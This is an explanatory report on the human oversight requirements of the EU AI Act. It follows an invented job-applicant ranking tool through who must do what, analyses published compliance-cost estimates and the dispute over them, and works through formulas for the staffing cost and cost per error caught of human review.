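# The cost, confidentiality and feasibility of human oversight requirements for AI providers

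## What human oversight rules require, and of whom

In AI regulation, human oversight means the arrangements that let people monitor an AI system in use, interpret its outputs, disregard or override them, and stop the system. The most detailed rules on it are in the European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, and imposes few or no duties on most other systems. Its strictest duties, which include human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that score loan applicants, mark exams or sort job applications. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives as part of the reason that people often cannot find out why a system produced a particular result, so they struggle to judge whether, for instance, a hiring decision was unfair.

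### A tool that ranks job applicants

An invented example shows who has which duties. A small software firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The firm pays another company for access to a general-purpose AI model and has written its own software around it. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and other companies build their own systems on it. A large employer buys the tool. When a vacancy closes, the tool sends each application to the model with the job description, turns the model's answer into a score and a few lines of explanation, and shows the employer's recruiters a list ranked by score. The recruiters decide whom to invite. With four hundred applications and a busy week, they may read only the top thirty.

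The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether paid or free. Here that is the small firm. The employer is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, and a recruiter it assigns to monitor the tool is the overseer. The model company is also a provider, but of a general-purpose model rather than the ranking tool, so it does not bear the oversight duty for the tool. Article 25 does oblige it and the small firm to agree in writing what information and access the small firm will get.

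The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways a system can become high-risk. The first applies to AI that is itself a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, where that product needs an outside conformity assessment. The second is based on Annex III, a list of uses that includes recruitment (point 4(a)). The Commission's *Employment* page gives an automated job matching and ranking tool as an example.

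The small firm probably could not avoid the high-risk category by arguing that its tool only makes suggestions and a human decides. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, but the European Commission rules out the exemption for a system whose recommendations bear directly on which candidates reach an employer. As the law firm DLA Piper notes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a recruiter's formal responsibility for the final choice does not help if the output heavily influences who advances. The provider also has to design the tool with that recruiter in mind.

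### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 contains the oversight requirement. The wording below follows the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design and develop a high-risk system, including its interface, so that natural persons can effectively oversee it while it is in use. "Natural persons" means human beings, so on a plain reading a second AI system that checks the first cannot meet the requirement alone. Testing before sale does not count as oversight either, because people must be able to oversee the system while it is in use. Article 3 contains about 70 definitions but does not define "human oversight" or "effective". The small firm therefore has to work out from the later paragraphs what would be enough, and it bears the risk of getting this wrong.

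Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Fundamental rights matter most for a ranking tool, which might, for example, mark applicants down for career breaks and so push women down the list. The provider has to consider these risks both when customers use the system for its intended purpose and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The provider's own statements determine the intended purpose. These include its sales material and the instructions for use, which tell deployers about the system's purpose and proper operation. A firm whose website promises that the tool will choose whom to hire would have trouble arguing later that it only suggests an order for reading applications. The small firm also has to consider an employer who misuses the tool by rejecting everyone who scores below 60 without opening any of their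 applications, although the instructions describe it as an aid to reading.

Paragraph 2 also emphasizes risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, documentation and accuracy. This makes oversight a backstop, which is hard for a recruiter to provide because the remaining errors are those that the provider missed or could not fix, even with access to the code and the test results.

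Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A tool that sends rejection letters on its own, for example, needs stronger measures than one that only sorts a list of applicants. The Act gives no scale for deciding how strong the measures must be, so a provider must make its own judgment and be ready to defend it.

The same paragraph divides oversight measures into two types, and a provider may rely on either or both:

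- Measures under 14(3)(a) are ones that the provider builds into the system before sale, where this is technically feasible. In the ranking tool this could be a screen that shows which parts of an application drove the score, or a setting that blocks any rejection until a recruiter has opened the file.
- Measures under 14(3)(b) are ones that the provider identifies before sale but that are suitable for the deployer to carry out. The small firm might specify that recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked applications every week, or that two recruiters compare notes before they close a vacancy.

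In both cases the provider has to identify the measure, so the small firm must specify how its system should be overseen even if its customers do all the overseeing. How far the firm is responsible when an employer skips the weekly sample depends on Articles 25 and 26 as well as on this paragraph.

Paragraph 4 comes closest to a specification. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

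- (a) Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation so as to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. A recruiter would need to know, for instance, that the tool is less reliable on applications in Polish than in English, if that is so, and would need some means of noticing that scores have drifted since last month.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The paragraph singles out systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions. A ranked list of candidates is a clear case.
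- (c) Interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools and methods exist. A score of 82 could mean an 82% chance of doing well in the job, or a better application than 82% of the others, or nothing at all beyond a place in the order. Recruiters who guess wrong will misuse an accurate score.
- (d) Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter can invite the candidate in 212th place, or put the list aside for a post that the tool handles badly.
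- (e) Intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This is easy to picture for a robot arm. For a ranking tool, a safe state presumably means that the applications wait unsorted and no rejection letters go out.

These abilities differ widely in what they cost to provide. A competent programmer can add an override and a stop button in days. Understanding and interpretation depend on knowledge, some of which the model company holds and may not want to share. Point (b) requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, but a recruiter who is aware of the bias can still exhibit it.

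Paragraph 4 is also a duty to enable oversight, so the small firm must make it possible for the recruiter to understand, doubt and overrule the ranking. Whether the recruiter does so is largely a matter for the employer. The first four paragraphs contain no figures, such as a minimum number of overseers, a minimum time per decision or a share of outputs that someone has to check. This allows sensible arrangements in very different settings, but it also means that two careful companies could read the same text and budget very different sums.

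Only paragraph 5 contains a number. It covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces, for example, with a database. A deployer may not act or make a decision based on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to the ranking tool. It also does not apply to a phone that checks its owner's face, because the Act does not count one-to-one verification as remote biometric identification.

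Systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt from the two-person check, but only where the check is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to a person losing their liberty or their right to stay in a country, so the Act's strictest oversight rule can be waived where errors may do the most harm. Even where the check is waived, Article 26(10) bars police who search recorded material, rather than searching in real time, from relying solely on the system's output to make a decision with adverse legal effects on someone.

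### What the employer has to do

Article 14 covers the design and supply of the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers. Its main oversight provision, Article 26(2), requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give those people the necessary support. Each of these conditions constrains the employer. For example, a trained junior recruiter who needs a manager's signature to depart from the ranking lacks authority. If "support" includes time, an employer also falls short when it gives a senior recruiter full authority but only six minutes per vacancy.

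Article 26(3) leaves the employer free to organise its own staff and resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. Other paragraphs require the employer to follow the instructions for use and to monitor the tool based on them. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may present a risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for products on the market) without undue delay, and must suspend use. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and it must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. If the tool also ranks current staff, for example for promotion, the employer must inform them and their representatives beforehand.

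### Dates, fines and the 2026 amendment

None of this binds the small firm or the employer yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force and postponed them. The amended dates are in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, part of an online edition of the Act that this non-profit organisation maintains:

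| Type of high-risk system | Example | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Ranking job applicants, credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I | AI safety component of a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

The delay for the ranking tool is sixteen months. According to the recitals of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators moved the date because technical standards and national authorities were both late, and because keeping the old date risked a significant rise in compliance costs.

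The amendment changed when Articles 14 and 26 apply, but not their wording. Neither article is among the changes listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the duties in the institute's updated *Article 26* are the same as before. The amendment did weaken Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Article 4 now requires them to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This change does not lower the standard for human overseers, who must still have the necessary competence under Article 26(2).

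The amended Act could also reduce the number of systems subject to Article 14. It lets the Commission limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to some AI in regulated products, where the product's own safety law gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. This option does not cover Annex III uses such as hiring.

The transitional rule in Article 111(2) also covers small firms, and it could matter more to them than anything else in the amendment. If a system was on the market before the high-risk duties began to apply to it, those duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Under Recital 39, one lawfully sold unit brings later units of the same type and model under the rule, as long as the design stays the same. So a firm that sells its first copy in November 2027 and then leaves the design alone could go on selling it without meeting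 Article 14. It is unclear how long a firm could do this with a product built on another company's model, because model companies replace their models often and a new model behind the same interface might count as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

Providers and deployers face the same maximum fine. A provider that breaches its duties under Article 16, which include compliance with Article 14, or a deployer that breaches Article 26, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*. For small and medium-sized enterprises, and since the amendment for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the cap is whichever is lower. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million,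 and a software firm with a turnover of €4 million up to €120,000. The authority that sets the fine must weigh the gravity of the breach, any negligence, and the technical and organisational measures that the company had in place. Because different companies built the model and the ranking tool, that authority would be a national one rather than the Commission's AI Office, which supervises systems whose maker also developed the underlying model.

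The oversight rules create four burdens for the small firm and the employer. They have to pay for interfaces, documentation, training and, above all, overseers' working hours. They have to rely on human ability, and a recruiter with every power listed in Article 14(4) may still fail to notice that a ranking is wrong. Confidentiality is also a problem, because an overseer may need to know trade secrets of the small firm or the model company, and a provider may need to see the employer's confidential data. Finally, responsibility is unclear, because three companies each control part of the system and the recruiter who has to answer for the result works for only one of them.

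## Official and independent estimates of the cost

Money is the only one of these four burdens with published figures, and most of the figures derive from one study that the European Commission ordered before it proposed the AI Act. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) forecast what companies would spend on five requirements, including human oversight. The team came from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. They finished in April 2021 and worked from the Commission's 2020 White Paper, so they estimated the cost of a policy outline rather than of Article 14 as now worded.

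### From minutes to euros

Renda and colleagues used the Standard Cost Model, a method of Dutch origin that many European governments use to work out what a rule costs those who must follow it. The analyst lists the tasks that the rule creates, estimates how long a normally efficient firm needs for each, and multiplies the time by a wage. Purchases and extra staff come on top:

cost of a requirement = (minutes ÷ 60) × hourly wage + purchases + extra staff

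The times came from tables drawn up for the German government. These give standard minutes, at each level of complexity, for activities such as learning about a new duty, filling in forms or holding a meeting. The wage was €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector.

Human oversight fitted this method badly, as Renda and colleagues admit. They did not know how many existing systems lacked adequate oversight, what kind of oversight would count as meaningful for a given use, or whether firms would have to redesign their systems. So they assumed that a firm would take three actions:

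| Assumed action | Minutes | Labour at €32 an hour | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring dedicated staff | 600 | €320 | €6,400 a year for a tenth of a data scientist's time |
| Upgrading software | 540 | €288 | €500 for additional software |
| Training staff | 480 | €256 | none |
| Total | 1,620 | €864 | €6,900 |

The total for human oversight is €7,764 a year, about 27% of the €29,277 for all five requirements. Only the robustness and accuracy requirement costs more, at €10,733.

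The sum is less precise than it looks, because the cost of the data scientist makes up 82% of it and Renda and colleagues offer the tenth of a post only as an example. A tenth of a post is 195 hours a year, or just under four hours a week, based on the 260 working days of 7.5 hours that they use elsewhere. If a system needed half a post, oversight alone would cost about €33,400, more than their figure for all five requirements.

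The study's estimate leaves out most of the design work that Article 14 now requires. Nine hours of labour and €500 of software would not be enough to give the ranking tool a screen that explains its scores. Under a different requirement, the provision of information, the study lists design changes that would make a system explainable, but it does not estimate their cost.

### The notional "AI unit"

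To extend their cost estimate from one AI system to the whole economy, Renda and colleagues needed to know how many systems there were. Nobody had a count, so they divided forecasts of European spending on AI by €170,000. They took this figure as the value of an average custom-built system, citing the websites of a few companies that sell such work.

In one illustration, there are three developers. The first sells the same system to three customers for €50,000 each, the second builds a system for a single customer for €190,000, and the third builds a more advanced one for €340,000. Total spending is €680,000, or four units of €170,000, although only three systems have to go through compliance.

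In symbols, if M is total spending on AI, V the value of a unit and C the yearly cost of compliance per unit, then

total cost = (M ÷ V) × C = M × (C ÷ V)

Dividing the estimated compliance cost of €29,277 by the €170,000 reference cost of an average AI system gives 17.2%, which is the origin of the claim that the Act adds 17% to the cost of AI. Renda and colleagues say that the exact reference value matters little, because they asked industry experts to judge the compliance costs against it. This holds only if the experts judged those costs as percentages of that value. The time estimates for compliance tasks came from standard tables and do not fall when a system costs less. If the average system cost €85,000 and the tasks took just as long, compliance would add 34%.

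### Four assumptions that matter for oversight

Companies at the study's workshops said that €32 an hour was too low. Renda and colleagues replied that these companies worked in Europe's richer economies and that an EU average was a reasonable basis for an EU estimate. The German MEP Axel Voss (2022) agreed with the companies, arguing that a single wage does not account for how hard it is to find people who understand both AI and the law.

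The objection is stronger for oversight than for most of the other requirements, because pay makes up 94% of the oversight figure. The "experienced" data scientist in the model costs €64,000 a year, or about €33 an hour, which is roughly the sector's average wage even though such specialists are scarce. Doubling all pay in the model would raise the cost of human oversight to about €15,000 and the total for the five requirements to about €53,000, or 31% of the unit's value.

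Renda and colleagues left legal advice out of their estimate because they could not estimate how many hours a firm would need, though survey responses and desk research put its price at €250 to €1,600 an hour. At the lowest rate, the €864 they allow for oversight tasks would buy less than three and a half hours. A firm that has to decide for itself how strong its oversight measures must be under Article 14(3) could easily use more than that.

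The second assumption is that costs rise in proportion to the price of the system. A system worth €1.7 million counts as ten units and is assumed to need a full-time data scientist for oversight, while one worth €17,000 is assumed to need less than 20 hours a year. This makes it easy to scale the estimate up to the whole economy, and it may be roughly right for testing and documentation, since complex systems need more of both. But the work of overseeing a ranking tool depends on how many applications it ranks and how often it is wrong, not on what it cost to build.

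Intellera (2022), a consultancy that re-examined the compliance costs of small and medium-sized companies, identified both this linear scaling and a third assumption. The third is the most serious for human oversight, because Renda and colleagues did not distinguish providers from deployers. They reasoned that the rules would apply to products sold to end users, and that developers would pass their costs on to customers anyway. Who pays first makes little difference to the total when a cost arises once, during development. But oversight also has to happen at every customer, for as long as the customer uses the system.

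If fifty employers buy the ranking tool for €3,400 each, their spending adds up to €170,000, so they count as one unit in the model. They share a tenth of a data scientist's working time, which gives each employer just under four hours of oversight a year. The calculation leaves out the recruiters' own hours, which depend on the number of applications. The €7,764 is therefore best read as a guess at what a provider might spend to make oversight possible, plus a token amount for carrying it out.

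The €29,277 estimate is for a firm that does none of the required work already. Renda and colleagues corrected for this with a "business as usual" discount. They ranked 17 sectors by how intensively they use data, assumed that the top one, information technology, was already doing half of the work, and gave the other sectors proportionally smaller discounts. Transport firms, for example, started with a discount of under 6%. They also assumed that the other sectors would catch up over time. By 2025 the average discount reaches 36%, which lowers the forecast to €18,629 per unit, or 11% of the unit's value.

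Some discount is clearly right, since companies test their products whether or not the law requires it. But the ceiling of one half is an assumption, and data intensity is a poor indicator of oversight, because a bank can keep excellent records and still employ nobody with the time or authority to question a credit score.

### The dispute over €31 billion

The study became controversial a few months after it appeared. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) forecast that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which Haataja and Bryson call a "high-profile US lobbyist" in their analysis of the Commission's figures.

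CEPS replied in September, in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), that Mueller had probably applied the 17% from its study to the higher forecast of all European AI investment from 2021 to 2025. CEPS objected that the main duties would apply only to high-risk systems, which it had assumed to be 10% of the total, and that even the providers of those systems would already be doing part of the work.

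Adding up the yearly forecasts in the study shows how much each objection is worth:

| What the forecast for 2021–2025 covers | EU total |
|---|---|
| All AI systems, no discount for existing practice | €31.3 billion |
| 10% of AI systems, no discount | €3.1 billion |
| 10% of AI systems, with the discount | €2.4 billion |
| The same, with the lower forecast of AI investment | €1.0 billion |

The first row matches Mueller's total. Renda and colleagues included that row because the Commission was still considering a law that would have covered every AI system. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) lists this option alongside one limited to high-risk systems. CEPS was therefore right that €31 billion was a forecast for a law that the EU did not adopt.

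Most of the gap between the estimates comes from the share of systems that count as high-risk. Much of the argument is about the discount for existing practice, but that discount removes less than a quarter of what is left. Mueller seems to agree, since Wired's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) quotes him as saying that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk".

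His own estimate was 35% of the economy by value, much higher than 10%, because he counted whole sectors, including education, finance and health. CEPS pointed out that the Act covers only particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide admissions, but not every piece of software in a school. Even a 35% share would have given an estimate of about €11 billion before any discount.

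The 10% share is also an assumption. CEPS defends it by citing the Commission's expectation of 5% to 15%, which would put the discounted five-year total between €1.2 billion and €3.6 billion. Renda and colleagues say that the true share is unknown and would partly depend on how companies react. Some of the companies they interviewed said they might stay out of regulated uses altogether, which would lower total compliance costs only because some products would never be made.

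If the discount applied evenly to all five requirements, human oversight would make up about €640 million of the €2.4 billion. This is the closest the 2021 study comes to an EU-wide figure for oversight, and it has all the weaknesses of the estimate that oversight takes a tenth of a data scientist's time.

### Quality management and the small firm

The two sides also argued about quality management systems, which are the written procedures, records and audits that a company uses to make sure its products meet requirements. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, but not deployers, to have one. A quality management system covers all of a provider's duties, so nobody can say how much of its cost is due to human oversight, but it is the largest single cost that a small provider is likely to face.

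Renda and colleagues estimated this cost separately from the €29,277. Their numbers come from two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees bringing one medical device to market. Six of the eleven respondents at a workshop called his estimates the most realistic. If the company has no quality management system, it spends €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up, add an information security system and get one product assessed. After that it spends €71,400 a year, of which €62,400 is the salary of someone who maintains the system. Renda and colleagues label this line "oversight", but it does not cover a person who monitors an AI system in use.

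In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, the press release for his report, Mueller said that a typical small or mid-sized company with a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. Tech Monitor reported that the Commission called this claim false. CEPS suspected that Mueller had simply added €330,000 and €71,400. He probably had, but CEPS had done the same in its own study, which gives the cost for such a company as €264,400 to €401,450, including maintenance.

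A better objection is that Mueller's report applied the €400,000 figure to small businesses, which it defined as having up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover, whereas Cobbaert's company had 100 employees. For a company with 50 employees, the study estimates €216,000 to €319,000. In 2022, Voss wrote that setting up a quality management system costs "at least" €400,000, although that is the top of the study's range and its estimate for setup alone is €80,000 to €160,000.

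Mueller also told Wired that his figure included quality management. The €400,000 does include it, but the €31 billion matches a row of the study that does not. Commission staff said they had deliberately left quality management out of their assessment because most companies that make AI systems already have a quality management system, and counting it would be "misleading". That reasoning is fair for established makers of medical devices but much less convincing for a young software firm that sells a ranking tool, and Renda and colleagues expected small companies to be less likely to have such a system.

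To adapt Cobbaert's figures to smaller companies, they treated half of most set-up and audit costs as fixed and let the other half rise with the number of staff. They treated the yearly audit and the maintenance salary as entirely fixed. The formula gives the following first-year costs for a company that starts without a quality management system and sells one product:

| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
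|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

A company with ten employees pays about two thirds as much as one with a hundred, and so more than six times as much per employee. The even split between fixed and variable costs is again an assumption, but it is hard to dispute that smaller firms pay more per employee. A firm of either size has to read the law, write the procedures and keep them up to date, and it has to do so before it knows how many copies it will sell.

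The firm with the ranking tool would avoid some of these costs because, under Article 43(2) of the final Act, providers of hiring tools check their own compliance. Cobbaert's figures include fees for a notified body, an outside organisation that audits the company and reviews the product. Without these audits and reviews, the range for 50 employees falls to about €156,000 to €231,000. The study's figures may also be too high for companies that already have a quality management system. According to its text, such companies would be paying for maintenance anyway, but its totals still include the €62,400 for them.

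Renda and colleagues are too confident in concluding that the rules "would not make investments substantially unprofitable". Their benchmark is an estimate that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, cost companies €330 to €495 per employee. Their own figures for a company with 100 employees and no quality management system are about eight times as high.

The formula leaves out some costs that fall hardest on small companies. A start-up association told the team that small firms more often have to hire outside lawyers because they have none on the payroll. They also tend to lack their own testing facilities. If a product needs outside certification, the firm has to wait for it before it can sell anything, and the study does not estimate the cost of the delay. Workshop participants proposed shared platforms for testing and legal advice, and mentioned that Singapore subsidises testing for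 small companies.

The companies that build the largest models can spread compliance costs over much larger budgets than the ranking firm can. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that even the strictest rules then proposed for general-purpose models would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in such a model. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules. Its figures cover duties on models, which do not include human oversight under Article 14, but they still show what a compliance team costs relative to a very large budget.

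### Estimates since 2021

More recent figures are higher, but they are not independent of the earlier ones. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, March 2026) says that a company with 50 workers making an AI tool for machinery, medical devices or radio equipment would face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000, and then up to €150,000 a year. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl heads DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, and was asking legislators to postpone the high-risk duties and loosen them for these products.

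She attributes the €320,000 to the 2021 study, where it matches the top of the range for a company with 50 employees and no quality management system. But she is writing about manufacturers that, she says, already work under some of the world's strictest product rules. Many of them will have such a system, and the study's range for a 50-employee company with one is €159,000 to €202,000. Both ranges include the first year of maintenance.

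The €600,000 figure comes from a 2025 study by the German AI Association. Bonefeld-Dahl's note on it lists €300,000 in yearly operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. These add up to €600,000, so half of what she presents as an initial cost appears to be a yearly cost, and the further €150,000 a year she gives may count some of the same spending twice.

She cites a DIGITALEUROPE estimate of €3.3 billion a year for the whole economy, more than four times the €726 million that Renda and colleagues forecast for 2025 under their high-risk-only scenario. The €31 billion figure appears only in her article's headline.

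Her most useful evidence is the single case of a manufacturer that kept losing production at night because animals set off the light barriers that stop its machines when a person comes too close. It developed an AI camera to tell people from animals, looked at what the AI Act would require, and abandoned the project. A cost model based on the minutes that compliant firms spend would not include this loss. The requirements she lists include technical documentation, evidence on bias, penetration testing (simulated attacks to find security holes) and monitoring after sale, but not human oversight, so the case supports her argument about the Act as a whole better than any argument about Article 14.

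American critics have also questioned who pays. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, argues that the burden falls disproportionately on US companies because they are the leading suppliers of AI models and systems to the EU. This is consistent with the 2021 totals, which are based on European spending on AI, wherever the seller is based. Part of the cost attributed to the European economy would therefore fall first on foreign providers. How much of it European customers would pay depends on how far those providers can raise their prices, and Renda and colleagues simply assumed that they could.

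The press now also quotes a range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes this range to the Commission and says that it applies to systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, and that costs are higher for other systems. The ranking tool would probably be one of these other systems. The 2021 figure of €29,277 falls within the range, but this may be a coincidence. Mills names no Commission document, so readers cannot check which tasks or how many hours of human oversight, if any, the range covers.

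## What it costs to staff oversight

The 2021 study left out the hours of the people who use a system's output. Anyone who knows how many decisions a system makes can estimate those hours directly. For a system that makes many decisions, the cost of those hours soon exceeds every other oversight cost.

### Who pays for what

Some oversight costs arise once, or once per version, and others recur for as long as anyone uses the system. For the ranking tool they would usually fall like this:

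| Cost | When it arises | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Interface, alerts, stop function | Once, then at each redesign | Provider |
| Training material, user testing | Once, then with each major version | Provider |
| Connecting the tool to the employer's systems, writing procedures, first training | Once | Deployer |
| Reviewers' hours | Every year | Deployer |
| Refresher training, escalation of hard cases, records | Every year | Deployer |
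| Cover for holidays and sickness | Every year | Deployer |

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), divides the work between provider and deployer in much the same way in its non-binding guide to human oversight. The provider supplies the interface, the stop mechanism and a "forced error" mode, which produces deliberate mistakes in a test environment so the deployer can see whether its staff notice them. The deployer runs those tests and decides how much the system may do on its own. The guide also lists 32 documents that can help show compliance, of which 20 come from the provider, 11 from the deployer and one from both.

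A provider can spread its costs over all its customers. If the small firm spent €150,000 (an invented figure) on building and testing alerts, and fifty employers bought the tool, each employer's share would be €3,000. At €32 an hour, that would pay for fewer than 100 hours of a recruiter's time. Employers cannot share recruiters in the same way, because each employer has its own applications to read.

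Deployers can easily underestimate their own one-off costs. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026), a study of breast screening in Norway, points out that local validation, pilot tests and quality checks take up the time of radiologists, medical physicists and IT staff. Many of these staff are already in short supply.

### The staffing formula

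The cost of reviewers' hours is a simple product:

yearly cost = decisions × share reviewed × (minutes per review ÷ 60) × hourly wage

Suppose, with invented figures, that a large employer receives 200,000 applications a year and its recruiters spend six minutes checking the tool's score on each. The checks would take 20,000 hours. At the 2021 study's wage of €32 an hour, they would cost €640,000, more than eighty times the study's yearly figure for human oversight.

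Oversight also takes more people than simple division would give. Hovda and colleagues count 180 seven-hour working days a year per radiologist, rather than the standard 226, to allow for sick leave, training, breaks and professional discussions. With the same allowance, the employer needs 16 full-time recruiters rather than 13. If it pays them for all 226 days, the cost rises to about €804,000.

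Only part of this is a cost of oversight. Without the tool, recruiters would have to read the applications anyway, and with it they still read the top-ranked ones to decide whom to invite. The extra work is mostly in reading lower-ranked applications, which the tool may have scored too low. But an employer that reads every application loses most of its reason for buying the tool.

### The cost of each error caught

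The benefit to the employer of spending €640,000 depends on how many errors there are and how many its recruiters notice. If 2% of the scores are wrong enough to change an applicant's chances, there are 4,000 errors a year. If recruiters catch half of the errors they see, full review catches 2,000 errors at €320 each.

The small firm then adds alerts that flag 5% of the applications, and these contain 60% of the errors. Recruiters read only the 10,000 flagged applications, which takes 1,000 hours and costs €32,000. They catch 1,200 of the 2,400 errors in them, at about €27 each. Nobody reviews the applications with the other 1,600 errors, so 2,800 errors get through in total, compared with 2,000 under full review.

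The general formula is

cost per error caught = cost of one review ÷ (share of reviewed cases that are wrong × share of those errors caught)

A review costs €3.20 whether or not the application was flagged. Reviewing only the flagged applications costs less per caught error because 24% of them have a wrong score, compared with 2% of all applications. For an employer that already reviews those, reviewing the other 190,000 would cost €608,000 and catch 800 more errors, at a much higher cost of €760 each.

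The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Changed assumption | Full review, per year | Per error caught | Alerts only, per year | Per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €640,000 | €320 | €32,000 | €27 |
| Wage is €64 an hour | €1,280,000 | €640 | €64,000 | €53 |
| A review takes two minutes | €213,000 | €107 | €11,000 | €9 |
| Only 0.5% of scores are wrong | €640,000 | €1,280 | €32,000 | €107 |
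| Recruiters catch a quarter of the errors they see | €640,000 | €640 | €32,000 | €53 |
| Alerts flag 20% of applications | €640,000 | €320 | €128,000 | €107 |
| Flagged applications contain only 20% of the errors | €640,000 | €320 | €32,000 | €80 |

Since the formulas only multiply and divide, the inputs that could plausibly vary by the largest factor matter most. Wages might differ by a factor of two or three, but the share reviewed differs by a factor of twenty between the two designs, so it has the largest effect on the yearly cost. The error rate has the largest effect on the cost per error, and an employer may have little idea what it is. The employer will know even less about how many errors the alerts miss, because it can only find out by reading applications that raised no alert.

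The provider's design affects how much of an AI system's work people need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For the employer with 200,000 applications, a gap of that size would change review costs by about €61,000 a year, but a buyer given only the accuracy figures would see almost no difference between the two tools.

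Regulators may also limit the employer's choice. AESIA says the usual recommendation for high-risk uses is to have a person validate each action before it takes effect, even at high volume. An employer that followed this advice would pay for full review.

### How long reviews take

Six minutes is a plausible time for checking paperwork. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) examines SNAP, the programme that helps low-income households in the United States buy food. In some states, experienced staff double-check a caseworker's decision before any money goes out. In one state, a check of income alone took under five minutes, and a broader check took about seven and a half in timing exercises. Chohlas-Wood prices this work at $40 an hour, including employee benefits.

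Radiologists are much faster. In the Norwegian data, the median time to read a screening mammogram was 25 seconds. The mean was 41 seconds because a few examinations take much longer than the rest, so a budget based on the median would underestimate the work by almost 40%. Hovda and colleagues rounded up to a full minute because some of the work happens outside the recorded time. At that rate, having two radiologists read each of the 247,122 examinations in 2024 would take 6.5 person-years, or 9% of the radiologists' working time.

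The figure of €27 per caught error may be too low, because cases that raise an alert can take longer than average to review. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations the AI had tagged as normal, 30 seconds on unclassified ones and 99 seconds on those where it raised a safety-net alert. If flagged job applications took six times as long as the rest, or 36 minutes, reviewing the alerts would cost €192,000 a year, or €160 per caught error, which is still half the price of full review.

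An employer could save money by allowing less time per review, but recruiters would probably catch fewer errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application once they are promoted. With less time, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. The table's two-minute row therefore understates the cost of each caught error. If recruiters caught a third as many errors in a third of the time, each caught error would cost €320 again.

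### Staffing patterns

The draft European standard on human oversight distinguishes retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring, which need quite different rotas.

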